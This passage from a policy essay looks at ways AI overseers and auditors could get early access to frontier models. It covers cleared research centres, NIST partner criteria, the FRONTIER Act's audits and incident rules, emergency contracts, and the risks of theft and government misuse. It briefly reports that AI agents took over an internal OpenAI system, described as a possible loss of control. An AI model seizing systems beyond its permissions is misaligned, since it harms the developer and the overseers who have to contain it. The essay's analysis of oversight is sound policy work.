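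The biggest drawback may be that competitors could use the released model in their own research or train their models on its answers. According to the essay, the benefits are probably still larger, and filters might block some of this use. The essay also considers the opposite strategy, in which companies keep the gap wide so that defenders always have much better models than attackers. That would be costly and take great discipline, and the public might later face a sudden jump in AI ability unprepared.

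General release is a poorly targeted way to give overseers stronger models. Criminals would get the model on the same day, and the public version would carry the filters that hampered Hugging Face's responders in July. Overseers also wouldn't get an exploratory model like Model 2 unless the company had to prepare that for customers too. The essay argues that a release to selected researchers and officials loses most of the benefits of a public one, but the benefits it has in mind include public awareness and less concentrated power. An agency that only wants to test a model or use it to search its own network could get most of what it needs from limited access.

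A footnote in the essay suggests that once models can automate most AI research, companies should have to release each one to the public before using it for that research. A company in a hurry to use its new model would have a reason to release it quickly, whereas today it can use the model privately for as long as it likes.

### Cleared research centres and public criteria

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department choose the research centres that check the government's classified standard. Besides Lincoln Laboratory, Liu names MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All have done AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies that run the review. The main benefit of using them would be avoiding the months that new auditors spend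 waiting for clearance.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers, but they still depend on the Defense Department, which houses the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong, and the public would probably not see the criticism. Liu's plan also covers only models in the voluntary review, so it would not get companies to submit models sooner. A centre could check the benchmark before any model arrived, so that the check would not use up part of the 30-day review.

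In the other half of the plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function. Organisations could then prepare their security and paperwork before the next model arrived, which would shorten negotiation.

How much an oversight body would benefit depends on whom the criteria cover. Public bodies that investigate AI incidents could use the model in their work before its general release if the criteria included them. If the criteria covered only power companies and banks, the body that has to oversee the developer could get the model later than the developer's customers.

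### Mandatory audits

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would give some outsiders a legal right to see inside AI companies. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to two House committees that day, with no further action as of September. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Parekh writes that Democrats will then control both chambers and that Senate Democrats are preparing their own AI bill.

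The bill's duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | The yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate |
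| Who does it | An independent auditor that the company hires | A licensed "independent verification organization" that the company hires |
| What the government gets | A redacted report | A report at least every six months, at the same time as the company |

Both kinds of auditor could demand access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The continuous assessment explicitly covers the dangers of internal use, so an auditor could learn of a new internal model as soon as staff began using it. The company could impose security rules, but the auditor would have to describe any important limit on its access.

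If an assessment required testing a model, the testing would presumably count as access to a system. But the bill calls for auditors to judge a company's safety measures and does not specify tests of each model, so a company could dispute a request for weeks of white-box access. The bill also does not entitle the auditor or the government to use the model as a tool.

Some of the bill's other rules would get information to officials sooner. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model. The definition does not require that anyone be hurt, and it does not exclude tests. OpenAI's staff found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system. If that counted as loss of control, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

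It is less certain what officials could have done with the report. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The July attack fell far short of that, so officials would have had to argue that a much worse incident was imminent.

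The audits would also start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, and the largest companies could wait up to a year after the first suitable auditor got a licence. If the bill became law in January 2027, they might not need to hire one until mid-2028, by which time developers would have released and replaced several generations of models.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry complained that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft were too aggressive. State governments have a different reason to object. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors have laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act in mind. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which seems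 safer while nobody knows how well the federal audits would work.

### Standing contracts for emergencies

None of these plans would guarantee an overseer a strong model and enough computing power on the day an incident begins. METR relied on credits that OpenAI could have refused to donate. With a standing contract, an overseer could arrange model access and computing power in advance.

To be useful in an investigation like METR's, the contract would have to cover more than an ordinary purchase does. Investigators would need a version without the filters that block work on cyberattacks, enough reserved capacity to read thousands of transcripts at once, and security approval for confidential logs. The contract should also include the best internal model that the developer considers safe enough for its own investigators, because an agency with only released models would still be behind the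 developer's staff.

Some parts of an emergency supply already exist. GSA has negotiated discounts with no minimum order, and Anthropic promised the government computing power for testing and research when it got the export controls lifted in June. But neither guarantees access in an emergency. Agencies also need to practice with the tools before an incident, because an unused contract would leave staff to learn them during one.

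The expense depends on how large an incident the agency prepares for. At the rate of METR's investigation, about $22,000 per person per day, a team of ten working for 30 days would use:

$22,000 × 10 × 30 = $6.6 million

That sum is almost half of CAISI's 2026 budget. An agency would not spend it every year, but the supplier would probably charge something for keeping the capacity available. Several agencies could share one reserve, but they might all need it in the same week.

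The agency would also need a second supplier, in case the first was under investigation, and a standing exemption from export controls. The Commerce Department's June list of approved organisations shows such exemptions are possible. The exemption would matter more than the contract for a foreign body such as UK AISI.

### Theft, misuse and independence

Giving more people access to a model creates more ways to steal it. The America First Policy Institute warns that if a foreign government stole an internal model, it could have better hacking tools than the American agencies defending against it. The institute sees this as a reason to give the government early access, since a spy can steal the model from the company whether or not the government has it. But a second copy on a badly protected network would still make theft easier.

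How much early access raises the risk of theft depends on how the agency gets it. If officials use the model remotely on the developer's servers, there is no additional copy of the weights to steal. Someone with a stolen password could use the model until the company noticed, but could not take the weights. A classified network needs its own copy, so the safest arrangement is to test most models on the developer's servers and install only those that an agency needs for secret work. Monthly reports carry much less risk, although a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would also be worth stealing.

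Misuse by the government is a harder problem because the agencies with the strongest case for early access also have other missions. The NSA defends networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it reportedly used Mythos for offensive operations. A rule that sent it every strong internal model would also regularly supply it with new tools for attacking networks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous warfare shows that agencies and developers can disagree about which uses are acceptable, yet the institute's proposal doesn't limit what agencies may do with the models they receive.

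This danger would be reduced by sending models first to CAISI, which has no hacking mission, and by terms that allow only testing and defence, with logs that someone outside the agency could inspect. Executive Order 14409 provides for conditions on use, but its framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, spells out safeguards for emergency orders that restrict models. Each order would have to give reasons and expire after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, Congress would receive a copy, and the company could appeal. The June export order included none of these protections for Anthropic.

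Overseers also risk becoming dependent on the companies they check. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would choose and pay its own yearly auditor. It could not tie payment to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed organisations would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The bill does not specify whether free tokens from AI companies would count against an organisation's independence. If they do, METR might have to give up the tools that make its investigations possible or find someone else to pay for them.

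Congress could avoid that choice by charging developers a fee and letting overseers decide which company's models to buy with it. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.
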